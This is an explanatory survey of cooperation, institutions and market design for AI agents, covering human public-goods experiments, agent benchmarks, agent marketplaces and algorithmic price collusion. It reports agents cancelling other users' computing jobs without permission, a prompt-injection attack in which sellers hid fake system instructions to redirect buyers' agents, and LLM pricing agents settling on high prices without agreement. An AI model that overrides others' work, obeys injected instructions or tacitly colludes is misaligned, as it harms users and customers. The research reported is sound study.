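People in the laboratory often contribute about half their money in the first round and less as the game goes on. They may contribute out of kindness, or because they don't realise it costs them money.

In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments: Kindness or Confusion?* (1995), James Andreoni tried to separate deliberate contributions from mistaken ones. Some subjects played the ordinary game. Others played the same game, but he paid them according to how their earnings ranked. This fixed the total payout, so contributing could not make the group richer, and he could treat the remaining contributions as mistakes. A third group saw the rankings but received ordinary pay, which showed how much the rankings alone changed behaviour. He concluded that about 75 percent of subjects cooperated on average, and that about half of these were confused. The other half understood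 that they could earn more by keeping their money, but contributed anyway.

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban instead had subjects play with computers. The subjects knew that nobody else would benefit from their contributions, but they still contributed about 54 percent as much as people who played with each other. This suggests that confusion accounts for roughly half of the money contributed, whereas Andreoni's figure is the share of cooperators who were confused.

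Later researchers disagreed about how much cooperation comes from kindness rather than confusion. Many economists believed that a large group of people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) found the same pattern in people who played with computers. People who misunderstood how to earn the most contributed more, and passing the usual quiz on the rules did not guarantee understanding.

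However, people who contribute to a computer's pot may be following a habit from ordinary life, where contributing often pays off later. Confusion about the payoffs also can't easily explain why people pay to punish those who contribute little. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000) that many people do this, even when groups change every round, and that the punishment raises contributions.

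If about half of contributions come from confusion, explaining the payoffs clearly could reduce cooperation, whereas a clear explanation in a matching system would encourage honest ranking. A designer who relies on confusion would also lose contributions as people learned how the game works. To keep those contributions, the designer needs rules that give people who understand the game a reason to contribute.

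### Slips and forgiveness

One such reason is that people will meet again. If Ben can respond tomorrow to what Ana does today, she may do better by cooperating. But Ben may mistake an accident for an attack.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a seven in eight chance of another round each time. In most versions, each intended move had a one in eight chance of being changed to its opposite by a computer. Subjects saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. Games lasted eight rounds on average, and two people who always meant to cooperate had only a 12 percent chance of finishing a game of that length without a move being changed.

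Such slips reduce cooperation between players who use tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Suppose Ana and Ben both use it, and the computer turns one of Ana's moves into a defection. Ben defects in the next round, while Ana copies his earlier cooperation. Then she defects and he cooperates. They keep alternating until another slip, which may restore cooperation or make both defect. In the long run, each cooperates only half the time, however rare the slips are.

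A lenient player doesn't retaliate after the first defection. If Ben retaliates only after two defections in a row, Ana will provoke him by accident in one of every 64 pairs of rounds. A forgiving player goes back to cooperating after punishing. In the versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, and many were also forgiving.

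But people with other aims can exploit leniency. If Ana knows that Ben retaliates only after two defections in a row, she can defect every second round without provoking him. With the payoffs above, she averages 2.5 per round and he averages 1.

Communities can make it harder to defect every second round by increasing the penalty for repeated offences. Elinor Ostrom described such graduated sanctions in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of how people manage shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. Someone who breaks a rule for the first time may pay very little, while repeated or serious offences bring heavier penalties. A small fine shows offenders that somebody noticed, but doesn't ruin a person who made a mistake or had an emergency.

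Ostrom's evidence comes from communities that differed in many ways, so it cannot show how much the sanctions contributed. Törnberg (2026) notes in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that these communities also had rules on membership, monitoring and conflict resolution.

### Four institutions for AI agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting AI agents to cooperate in four games: the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game above, the traveller's dilemma, and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose prices from 2 to 5. If both choose 5, each earns 5, but if one chooses 4 instead, that seller earns 6 and the other earns 2. The same reasoning then makes 3 better than 4, and 2 better than 3. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money in the other's business, and the other decides whether to share the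 returns.

Six language models played in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions. They were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points and did not name the games. Without any institution, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

The researchers then added one institution at a time:

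- **Repetition:** The same agents play again with a probability of 80 percent after each round, and remember the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Agents change partners every round but see the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.
- **Mediators:** An agent can let a mediator choose its move. The mediator publishes in advance what it will do, depending on who else delegates.
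- **Contracts:** Agents can agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design and the agents voted on which to use. In the table, 0 percent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Institution | All six models equally common | After selection for high earners |
|---|---|---|
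| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediators | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

### Why cooperation is possible but not certain

The different scores are surprising because, in theory, all four institutions can support full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if a game has an outcome that every player strictly prefers to one of its equilibria, then each institution has an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. These equilibria don't rely on threats that players would not want to carry out. For repetition and reputation, the theorem also requires a high enough chance of further rounds, and it covers only the fuller version of reputation.

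For repetition, the proof uses a strategy called grim trigger. Ana and Ben each cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. With an 80 percent chance of another round, they can expect to play five rounds in all. If both cooperate throughout, each expects 10. If Ana defects now, she gets 3 in this round and 1 in each of the four further rounds she can expect, for a total of 7. Cooperation is worthwhile for her as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. However, a single accidental defection would end cooperation for good.

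A mediator can support cooperation even in a single round. Suppose it promises to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for anyone who delegates alone. If Ben delegates, Ana gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by acting herself. If Ben doesn't delegate and Ana does, the mediator defects for her, which is her best move. Delegating is therefore a dominant strategy. This mediator makes the moves itself, so it needs more power than the mediators that a group can replace with private messages.

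Contracts can go further by changing the payoffs. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that whoever defects pays the other 2. If Ben cooperates, Ana gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If Ben defects, she still gets 2 by cooperating, because he pays her, and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore dominant for both under the contract.

But mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every institution. If Ben defects in every round whatever Ana does, she gets 1 per round by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If he rejects every contract, she gains nothing by accepting one. The theorem shows that participants can sustain cooperation, but not how they would come to expect it of each other.

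In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, lead researcher Tewolde suggests that contracts did best because agents could easily see how they changed the incentives. Under a mediator, agents only have to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, they have to interpret a partner's record, and the fuller record made them do worse. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. The ranking applies only to these versions of the institutions, and Tewolde notes that reputation might work better if agents could first agree on what counts as good behaviour.

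Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. With payments between agents, Gemini without reasoning scored 114 percent, while Claude scored 56 percent because it was sometimes too generous to defectors.

### When mistakes help and when they hurt

GPT-4o's behaviour shows that erratic play can help others in one setting and hurt them in another. Without an institution, it cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, so its partners earned more than they would have from another defector. It scored 13 percent below the payoff from mutual defection. Under mediators, it often failed to delegate and scored 24 percent, while the other models scored between 58 and 87 percent. It sometimes identified the dominant action in its reasoning but still randomised to remain unpredictable.

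A language model checked the agents' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification, including misunderstanding of the rules, which it almost never found. This is weak evidence that the agents understood the rules, because an agent that misreads a rule will rarely give that as its reason.

Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common, as they might if users switched to the best performers. Without an institution, selection removed GPT-4o and with it most of the remaining cooperation. When the game was repeated or included mediators or contracts, models that cooperated badly earned less and became rare. Confusion and noise can therefore sustain some cooperation when the rules reward defection, but hinder it when the rules reward cooperation.

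Cooperation among the players isn't always good for everyone else. When sellers cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay for it.

### A market with cheaters

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested a wider range of institutions in a simulated market. Eighteen agents built on the model DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. They bartered with their neighbours, and could cheat by accepting an offer and keeping the goods they received without delivering their own. From round 51, the researchers added agents programmed to cheat every time, until these made up 16 of the 34 participants.

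| Institution | Total payoff of honest agents over 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 1,556 |
| Dropping bad trading partners | 1,352 |
| Escalating penalties from a regulator | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

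Mediators did well again, but agents with contracts completed fewer than a quarter as many trades as agents who could only send messages. Each contract required a proposal, a review and signatures, and many agents let offers expire or rejected them because they feared the penalty. In CoopEval, agents only had to vote on one contract and then accept or reject it. The success of an institution therefore depends partly on how easy it is to use.

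The regulator's penalties resembled Ostrom's graduated sanctions. It first warned agents that cheated often, then imposed rising fines, and finally suspended them, but they could regain good standing by behaving well. This institution came third in total payoff and distributed the gains most evenly.

Letting agents pay to punish each other worked much less well than it did in Fehr and Gächter's experiments with people. Ng and Shen think the agents left the punishing to others. If that were the only problem, the results would have been about the same as with messages alone. But honest agents earned only 189 in the first 50 rounds, before any cheaters arrived, compared with 318 in the market with only messages. The punishments themselves, or the fear of them, may have lowered earnings.

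The researchers ran each version only once, so small differences mean little. They also replaced the programmed cheaters with language models instructed to sabotage the mediated market. The most damaging of six attacks lowered honest agents' payoff by 13 percent, but the first attack raised it by 14 percent. The researchers attribute the increase to the extra trade the saboteurs brought, but it could also be due to chance.

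### Contracts that cannot cover everything

A contract can reward cooperation only if somebody can check whether it took place. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms whose AI agents build software together. A contract can force both to take part, but nobody can see how much effort they make. The payoffs below are one set that fits the paper's formula, again with Ana's first.

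| | Ben makes a high effort | Ben makes a low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes a high effort | 11, 11 | 9.5, 12 |
| Ana makes a low effort | 12, 9.5 | 9, 9 |

The total is highest, at 22, if both make a high effort. But if Ben makes a high effort, Ana gains 1 by slacking, and no penalty can stop her because the contract treats her the same either way.

The general theorem considers all the situations that might arise. A contract's language divides them into groups, and the contract must apply the same rule to every situation within a group. Write *W\**(*ω*) for the highest possible total payoff in situation *ω*, and *W<sub>M</sub>*(*ω*) for the total in the best equilibrium of selfish agents under mechanism *M*. The average loss is

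$$\Delta(M) = \mathbb{E}\big[W^*(\omega) - W_M(\omega)\big]$$

Huang and colleagues prove that this loss is positive for every mechanism written in the language, provided that under each mechanism there is a positive probability of a situation in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. Their proof is short. Selfish agents achieve less than the best total in those situations and at most the best total in all others, so the average loss is positive.

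The result therefore depends mainly on this condition. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* shows that the condition holds in social dilemmas where cheating leaves the same evidence as honest work, or where the largest possible penalty is smaller than the gain from cheating. It fails if contracts can cover every relevant detail or impose unlimited penalties for the wrong outcome. Accordingly, the paper's first version describes a loss that no "realistic" mechanism can remove, and its conference abstract describes one that no "common" mechanism can remove.

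The theorem also doesn't show whether the loss is large. In the example's best equilibrium, one firm makes a high effort and the other a low one, for a total payoff of 21.5. Under this payoff formula, the firms would get 10 in total if they did not cooperate at all, so the contract secures 96 percent of the possible gain. If both firms slack, which is not an equilibrium but could happen by mistake, the contract secures two-thirds of that gain.

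### The case for prosocial agents

Huang and colleagues propose building agents that maximise their own payoff plus *λ* times the group's total payoff, where *λ* measures how prosocial an agent is. If Ben makes a high effort, doing the same lowers Ana's own payoff by 1 but raises the total by 0.5, so she does it only if *λ* is at least 2. They prove that a high enough *λ* makes the best outcome an equilibrium when agents can identify that outcome and no one can deviate from it without lowering the total.

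They tested this with five language models in games with hidden effort. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's total, and gave the rest neither instruction. The table gives the share of prisoner's dilemmas that reached the best joint outcome, averaged over the models.

| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
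| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the total | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Contracts alone were clearly not enough for agents with selfish instructions. When effort was visible, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under an enforced contract shrank from 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. This supports the researchers' explanation that hidden effort causes the problem.

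The case for prosocial agents is weaker. The last row mainly shows that models can follow an instruction to choose the highest total. Models given neither instruction did almost as well once they had made an agreement, even an unenforced one. Any outcome short of the best also counts as a failure in these percentages. In a second game, the stag hunt, selfish agents with an enforced contract reached the best outcome only 32 percent of the time but earned 87 percent as much as prosocial agents without one.

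Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse, and suggest that agents could inspect each other's code before they cooperate. Tewolde argues that one cannot assume every participant in an open system has the same moral instructions. Owners would also have to agree to their agents acting prosocially. An agent that gives up its owner's profit for the group is misaligned if the owner wanted it to maximise profit, even though all owners could gain if every agent did the same.

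Prosocial agents may therefore suit a company that controls all the agents in a project better than a public marketplace. Among strangers, contracts and mediators can at least protect the parts of cooperation that someone can check.

### One agent for everyone or one for each person

Agents can also cooperate badly when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The users competed for limited resources, such as computing time or clinic appointments, but had room to compromise. The table gives the results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could message each other. The first two rows show shares of the best achievable value, and the third shows the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing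 theirs for good.

| Task | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Fixing software before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Scheduling clinic patients | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth task, agents placed group food orders or booked trips, and one user had a special request. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team did.

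When teams shared a computing budget, many agents never acted, and this became more common as teams grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission. Episodes in which they did this usually scored higher, so the measure of group success can reward behaviour that individual users would object to.

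Lack of information explained only some of the failures at the clinic. When patients' details arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually knew every relevant fact in 80 percent of the cases the team missed. The agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In the group orders, the user's agent nearly always sent the request, but the agent responsible for the order had often not yet received it when it completed the order.

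These problems look more like the confusion and slips in the experiments with people than like deliberate defection. Simple changes to the rules often helped. Three instructions to clinic agents raised Opus 5's success from 71 to 95 percent: book urgent patients the same day, act on what relatives say, and finish the booking before ending the call. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed group orders, 73 percent succeeded if checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46 percent if nothing was changed.

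The single agent has all the information, the authority to decide and no loyalty to one user. Because the experiment changes all of these at once, the comparison doesn't show that separate agents are bad in themselves. When the researchers told Opus 5's software agents the priority order, the team did about as well as one with a leader, and better than the single agent had done without that information. Users may also have good reasons to want their own agent, such as not wanting to share private information with one that serves their competitors.

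### Agents that adapt to the rules

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that incentives erode as participants adapt, so institutions must change to keep working. In their hypothetical example, AI agents make false restaurant bookings to keep tables available for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and some tables end up empty although the restaurant is officially full.

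Törnberg makes a similar argument about scientific journals for AI researchers. A journal could require agents to review other papers before submitting their own, but the agents might write superficial reviews or agree to praise each other's work. He recommends testing different rules on matched groups of agents, watching for unintended habits, and revising the rules under human authority.

Spectrum auctions offer a real example of the problem, since bidders can signal to each other even when sellers require round numbers.

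The experiments with AI agents test this argument only slightly. CoopEval kept each institution fixed and used the same six models throughout, so no agent could develop a new way to exploit the rules. Trivedi and colleagues also object that selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions, such as repeated meetings between partners who can recognise each other. CoopEval's repeated games guaranteed such meetings, but in an open market an agent could cheat and come back under a new name, escaping both its partner's retaliation and any penalty that rises with each offence. A mediator that carries out both sides of a trade is less vulnerable, because it doesn't need to know what either side did before.

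Agents that can change the rules may not do so. Huang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which agents fished from a shared pond and could renegotiate their contract every month. Many contracts set catch limits lower than necessary, and enforced contracts did not increase the total catch. The agents renegotiated clearly inefficient contracts only 12 percent of the time. Selfish agents tried to exceed the limit in 28 percent of rounds, even though the program enforced it.

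Revising rules also burdens participants, who have to unlearn old habits, as Boston's families did when the city changed its school assignment rule.

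## Markets in which software bids and bargains

The agents in the last two sections played games whose payoffs the experimenters wrote into the prompt. An agent that trades for a real person must first find out what that person wants. Evidence about such agents comes from two trials, in which employees of the AI company Anthropic let agents trade real goods for them, and from simulations with invented users. Records from markets in everyday use are mostly about pricing and advertising software, much of it far simpler than a language model.

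### Agents that misjudge their users

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling the AI model Claude what they liked to read. Agents built on Claude then pitched the books, haggled and struck deals with each other. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could check how accurately each agent judged its user's taste.

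A typical agent's ranking of ten books matched its user's on 61 percent of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but guessing would have put 22 or 23 pairs in the right order. The agents then traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their users.

A software agent can understand the rules and try to help its user, yet be wrong about what the user wants. Suppose participants choose books by serial dictatorship. Ana would most like the crime novel, but her agent believes she would prefer the biography and takes it when its turn comes. Strategy-proofness guarantees the best available result for the preferences an agent reports, so it cannot correct a report that is wrong about the person. The organiser would not notice the mistake, because the outcome is efficient for the reported preferences.

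An agent could ask its user more questions, or show the user each deal before closing it, but both take up time that the agent was supposed to save. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter on the economics of AI agents, describe users as trading off decision quality against saved effort. A rough guess at what the user wants may be good enough for choosing a free paperback but not for choosing a hospital residency.

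Project Swap followed an earlier trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 employees had agents buy and sell their belongings, each with a $100 budget. In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and users could not step in once trading began. One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. The purchase matched his taste, but the agent had no information about what he had at home.

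The researchers also ran three copies of the market for comparison. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Opus also sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market with a median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. In Project Swap, too, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

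People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Haggling rewards the better negotiator, but in a second-price auction an honest bid from Haiku gets the same result as the same bid from Opus. A strategy-proof rule could protect people who don't know that their agent is weak, as long as the agent knows what they want and can bid honestly. Neither trial tested such a rule. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, so an open market would probably be less friendly.

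### Too many options and the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which each customer's agent knew exactly what the customer wanted. One customer might want a plate of flautas at the lowest possible price from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent searched a catalogue, questioned the restaurants' agents and paid for one of their offers. A purchase that lacked any requested item or amenity was worth nothing to the customer.

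GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search tool returned the three best-matching restaurants. They did worse with an ordinary text search, and longer lists of results lowered performance further. In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, showing 100 results instead of 3 reduced the customers' total gain by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many they were shown.

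The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Every model chose the first of three offers at least 60 percent of the time, and some always did. If customers' agents behave like this, a restaurant gains more from answering quickly than from lowering its price.

A platform could remove the reward for speed by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together. Financial exchanges have a similar problem with traders who compete to be fastest. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) discusses batch auctions, which collect orders for a short time and execute them together. But prices then take longer to reflect new information.

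Some businesses in the simulation used false advertising, such as invented awards and reviews. Others used prompt injection, hiding fake system instructions in their descriptions that told customers' agents to choose them. Prompt injection often diverted all payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost everything. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But the attack shows how an agent can become misaligned during a purchase and start serving the seller instead of its user, even if it understands the market perfectly well.

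### Knowing too much about the other side

An organiser can also decide what agents learn about each other. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this choice on ten language models in simulated double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Three buyers and three sellers submitted their prices simultaneously. A program paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. If the bid was at least as high as the asking price, the pair traded at the midpoint between the two.

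In one condition, agents knew only the ranking of the buyers' values and the ranking of the sellers' costs. In another, they knew every exact value and cost. The table gives the share of the possible gains that five of the models achieved.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
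| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Exact information lowered the gains for nine of the ten models and for all six combinations of different models that the researchers tried.

Suppose Ana values an item at 80 and it costs Ben 40 to supply. If they know only the rankings, Ana might bid 70 and Ben might ask for 50, so they trade at 60. If they know the exact numbers, Ana bids 45 because Ben would still profit, and Ben asks for 75 because Ana would still profit. Her bid is below his asking price, so they don't trade, and the gain of 40 is lost. The auctions nearly always paired the right buyers and sellers. If every pair had traded, they would have produced over 99 percent of the possible gains. The losses came mostly from traders demanding too good a price, and were greatest in markets where even the smallest gain from a worthwhile trade was large.

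An agent that demands too much may still understand the rules. When Ana and Ben both know the numbers, any price from 40 to 80 can be an equilibrium. So can a bid of 40 and an asking price of 80, because neither side could gain by giving way. With exact information, the agents know how much there is to win but not which of these equilibria to expect.

The rankings were themselves useful information, so the experiment does not show that agents should know as little as possible. In a different task, where two agents bartered goods, the effect of exact information depended on the model and the number of kinds of goods. With two kinds, exact information lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 98 to 91 percent of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86 percent. With ten kinds, it helped nine of the ten models, because they needed the details to find good exchanges.

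An organiser may be able to use exact information without passing it on. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models in the bartering task, adding a third agent that was told to maximise the total gain and proposed an exchange that the two traders could only accept or reject. This mediator did best with exact information and came close to the maximum, whereas traders who bargained directly did better with rankings. But the experimenters gave the mediator the traders' true values. If it had to ask for them, the traders would have a reason to lie, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem limits what any mediator can achieve in that case.

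### High prices without an agreement

Pricing programs that repeatedly face the same rivals can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues showed this by simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their sellers used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price, given the prices all sellers charged in the previous round. The program usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates the table based on the result.

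Suppose Ana's and Ben's programs both charge 8, and Ana's tries 6. It attracts more customers for one round, but then Ben's program cuts its price too, and both earn less for a while. Ana's program lowers its estimate of what a price cut is worth. Ben's program does the same after trying its own price cuts, so both stay at 8. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did too, and then both gradually returned to high prices. This resembles the forgiving strategies that helped people cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, except that here cooperation means higher prices for customers.

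Two such sellers typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. With four sellers, the figure fell to 56 percent. The programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle down, or more than 2,000 years at one price change a day. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argue in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023) that such high prices may result from too little experimentation rather than sophisticated strategy.

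Language models can settle on high prices without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer instructed copies of GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit while setting prices against each other. The agents reached prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, although the instructions did not mention collusion. When the researchers added a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales, the agents charged less, but still more than the competitive price. Their written plans suggested that they were setting prices to avoid price wars.

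These agents do not misunderstand the market, and they earn the profit their owners asked for. They are hard to regulate because American law on price-fixing generally requires an agreement, and an organiser who looks for suspicious messages will not find any.

Auction rules can make this kind of collusion more or less likely. Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz simulated two Q-learning bidders in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022). The bidders often settled on low bids when the winner paid their own bid, but not when the winner paid the second-highest bid.

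Suppose Ana's and Ben's bidding programs both value an item at 10. In a first-price auction, if Ben's program bids 3, Ana's does best by bidding just above 3. The programs may push each other up to high bids, where they earn little. But if one tries a low bid, the other can learn that a slightly higher bid is enough to win, and both settle at low bids again. In a second-price auction, if Ben's program bids 3, Ana's pays 3 whether it bids 4 or 9, so it gains nothing by staying close to Ben's bid. Once it bids 9, Ben's program would have to pay 9 to win.

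This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result that second-price auctions make collusion safer. That result was about bidders who had already made a deal and could pay each other, whereas these programs have to arrive at low bids by trial and error.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that first-price auctions became more competitive when bidders learned the lowest bid that would have won. A program can then calculate what its other bids would have earned without trying them. This information helped because it concerned past bids, whereas the information that did harm in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions concerned how much a rival could afford to concede.

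### Pricing software at German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report their price changes to a public authority. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues used these reports in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Because they did not know which stations had bought the software, they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often or respond faster to rivals.

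Stations without a local competitor did not raise their margins after they apparently adopted the software. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it but rose if both did. The increase was 28 percent in the first version of the paper, from 2020. This pattern points to weaker competition rather than better forecasts of demand, which should also have helped stations that had no competitor or adopted alone. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which is consistent with the programs having to learn.

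This is the strongest evidence that algorithmic collusion happens outside simulations, but it is indirect. The researchers inferred who used the software and could not see how it worked. A supplier might, for example, have designed two stations' programs to follow each other's prices. The distinction makes little difference to customers, but a regulator would need different remedies for programs that learn to collude and programs designed to do so.

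### Google's advertising auctions

When somebody searches on Google, advertisers' software bids for places next to the results. Google has long sold these places in a variant of the second-price auction that accounts for how likely people are to click on each advertisement. Suppose Ana bids 10 per click and Ben bids 8, and Google expects 10 percent of people to click on Ana's advertisement and 5 percent on Ben's. Multiplying bids by click rates gives Ana a score of 1 and Ben a score of 0.4. Ana wins and pays 4 per click, the lowest price that would still match Ben's score.

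In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. He found that Google could raise advertising prices by adjusting its auction, and did so without serious concern about competitors. One adjustment, called squashing, brought advertisers' estimated click rates closer together. If Google treats Ben's click rate as 7.5 percent, his score rises to 0.6 and Ana pays 6 instead of 4, although nobody has changed a bid. Jerry Dischler, a Google executive, testified that some changes raised prices by about 5 percent for the typical advertiser, and that Google tended not to tell advertisers about pricing changes.

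Google also runs an exchange that sells advertising space on other companies' websites. A group of states led by Texas has accused it of manipulating the exchange's second-price auctions. The states allege that, under a programme called Bernanke, the tool that bid for many of Google's advertisers sometimes held back its second-highest bid. Suppose the tool's two best bids are 10 and 8 and the best outside bid is 5. If it submits both, the website receives 8. If it submits only the 10, the website receives 5, but the advertiser still pays 8. Google allegedly used the difference to raise bids in other auctions. This is like the deal in which Ana pays Ben not to bid, except that an intermediary arranges it without the bidders' knowledge. Google has acknowledged that the programme existed but denies wrongdoing.

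The states also allege that Google used advertisers' past bids to set individual minimum prices, at first without telling them. Honesty is a dominant strategy in a single second-price auction, but not in a series of them if the organiser uses earlier bids to set later minimums, even if it follows the rules of each auction. If Ana honestly bids 10 today and pays 4, Google can set her minimum at 9 tomorrow. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in a separate federal case that Google had illegally monopolised parts of this business, but mainly because it had tied its exchange to the software that websites use to sell their ad space.

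By 2019, when Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions, many competitors had already done so. One reason was distrust, since a bidder who pays their own bid doesn't have to worry that the exchange has invented a runner-up to raise the price. Another was that websites had begun to compare the results of several exchanges. Suppose the bids on one exchange are 10 and 4, and the only bid on another is 5. If the first exchange runs a second-price auction, it offers the website 4 and loses to the 5, although it had the highest bidder. A rule that works well for a single auction can therefore fail when that auction feeds into another. Google kept a second-price rule for search advertising.

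The shift also showed how professional bidders cope with a rule under which bidding their true value means paying too much. Shumpei Goke, Gabriel Weintraub and colleagues compared websites that switched at different times in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2022). Prices jumped by 35 to 75 percent immediately after the switch, which suggests that many bidders did not lower their bids enough. Prices then fell back as bidders adjusted. Software did not prevent the initial mistakes, but unlike families who rank schools, these bidders could correct them within weeks.

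### Proposals for economies of agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask how people should organise markets in which AI agents mostly deal with each other. They call such a market a sandbox economy, and classify these economies by whether somebody designed them or they emerged on their own, and by whether they are closed off from the human economy or affect it freely. They expect a huge agent economy to emerge without a plan and to be closely connected to the human one, so a crash among agents could also hurt people.

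One proposal is to let agents bid for scarce resources with equal budgets of a virtual currency, so that rich users can't outbid poor ones. Project Deal suggests that equal budgets are not enough, since everyone there had $100 but people with the weaker model got worse prices. Equal budgets also require reliable identities, because somebody who registers two agents gets two budgets.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", in which markets reward agents for working towards a shared goal, such as a scientific advance. This requires measuring each agent's contribution, which Huang and colleagues showed to be difficult when effort is hidden. The case for both proposals rests on economic theory and comparisons with existing markets, not on trials of the proposed rules.

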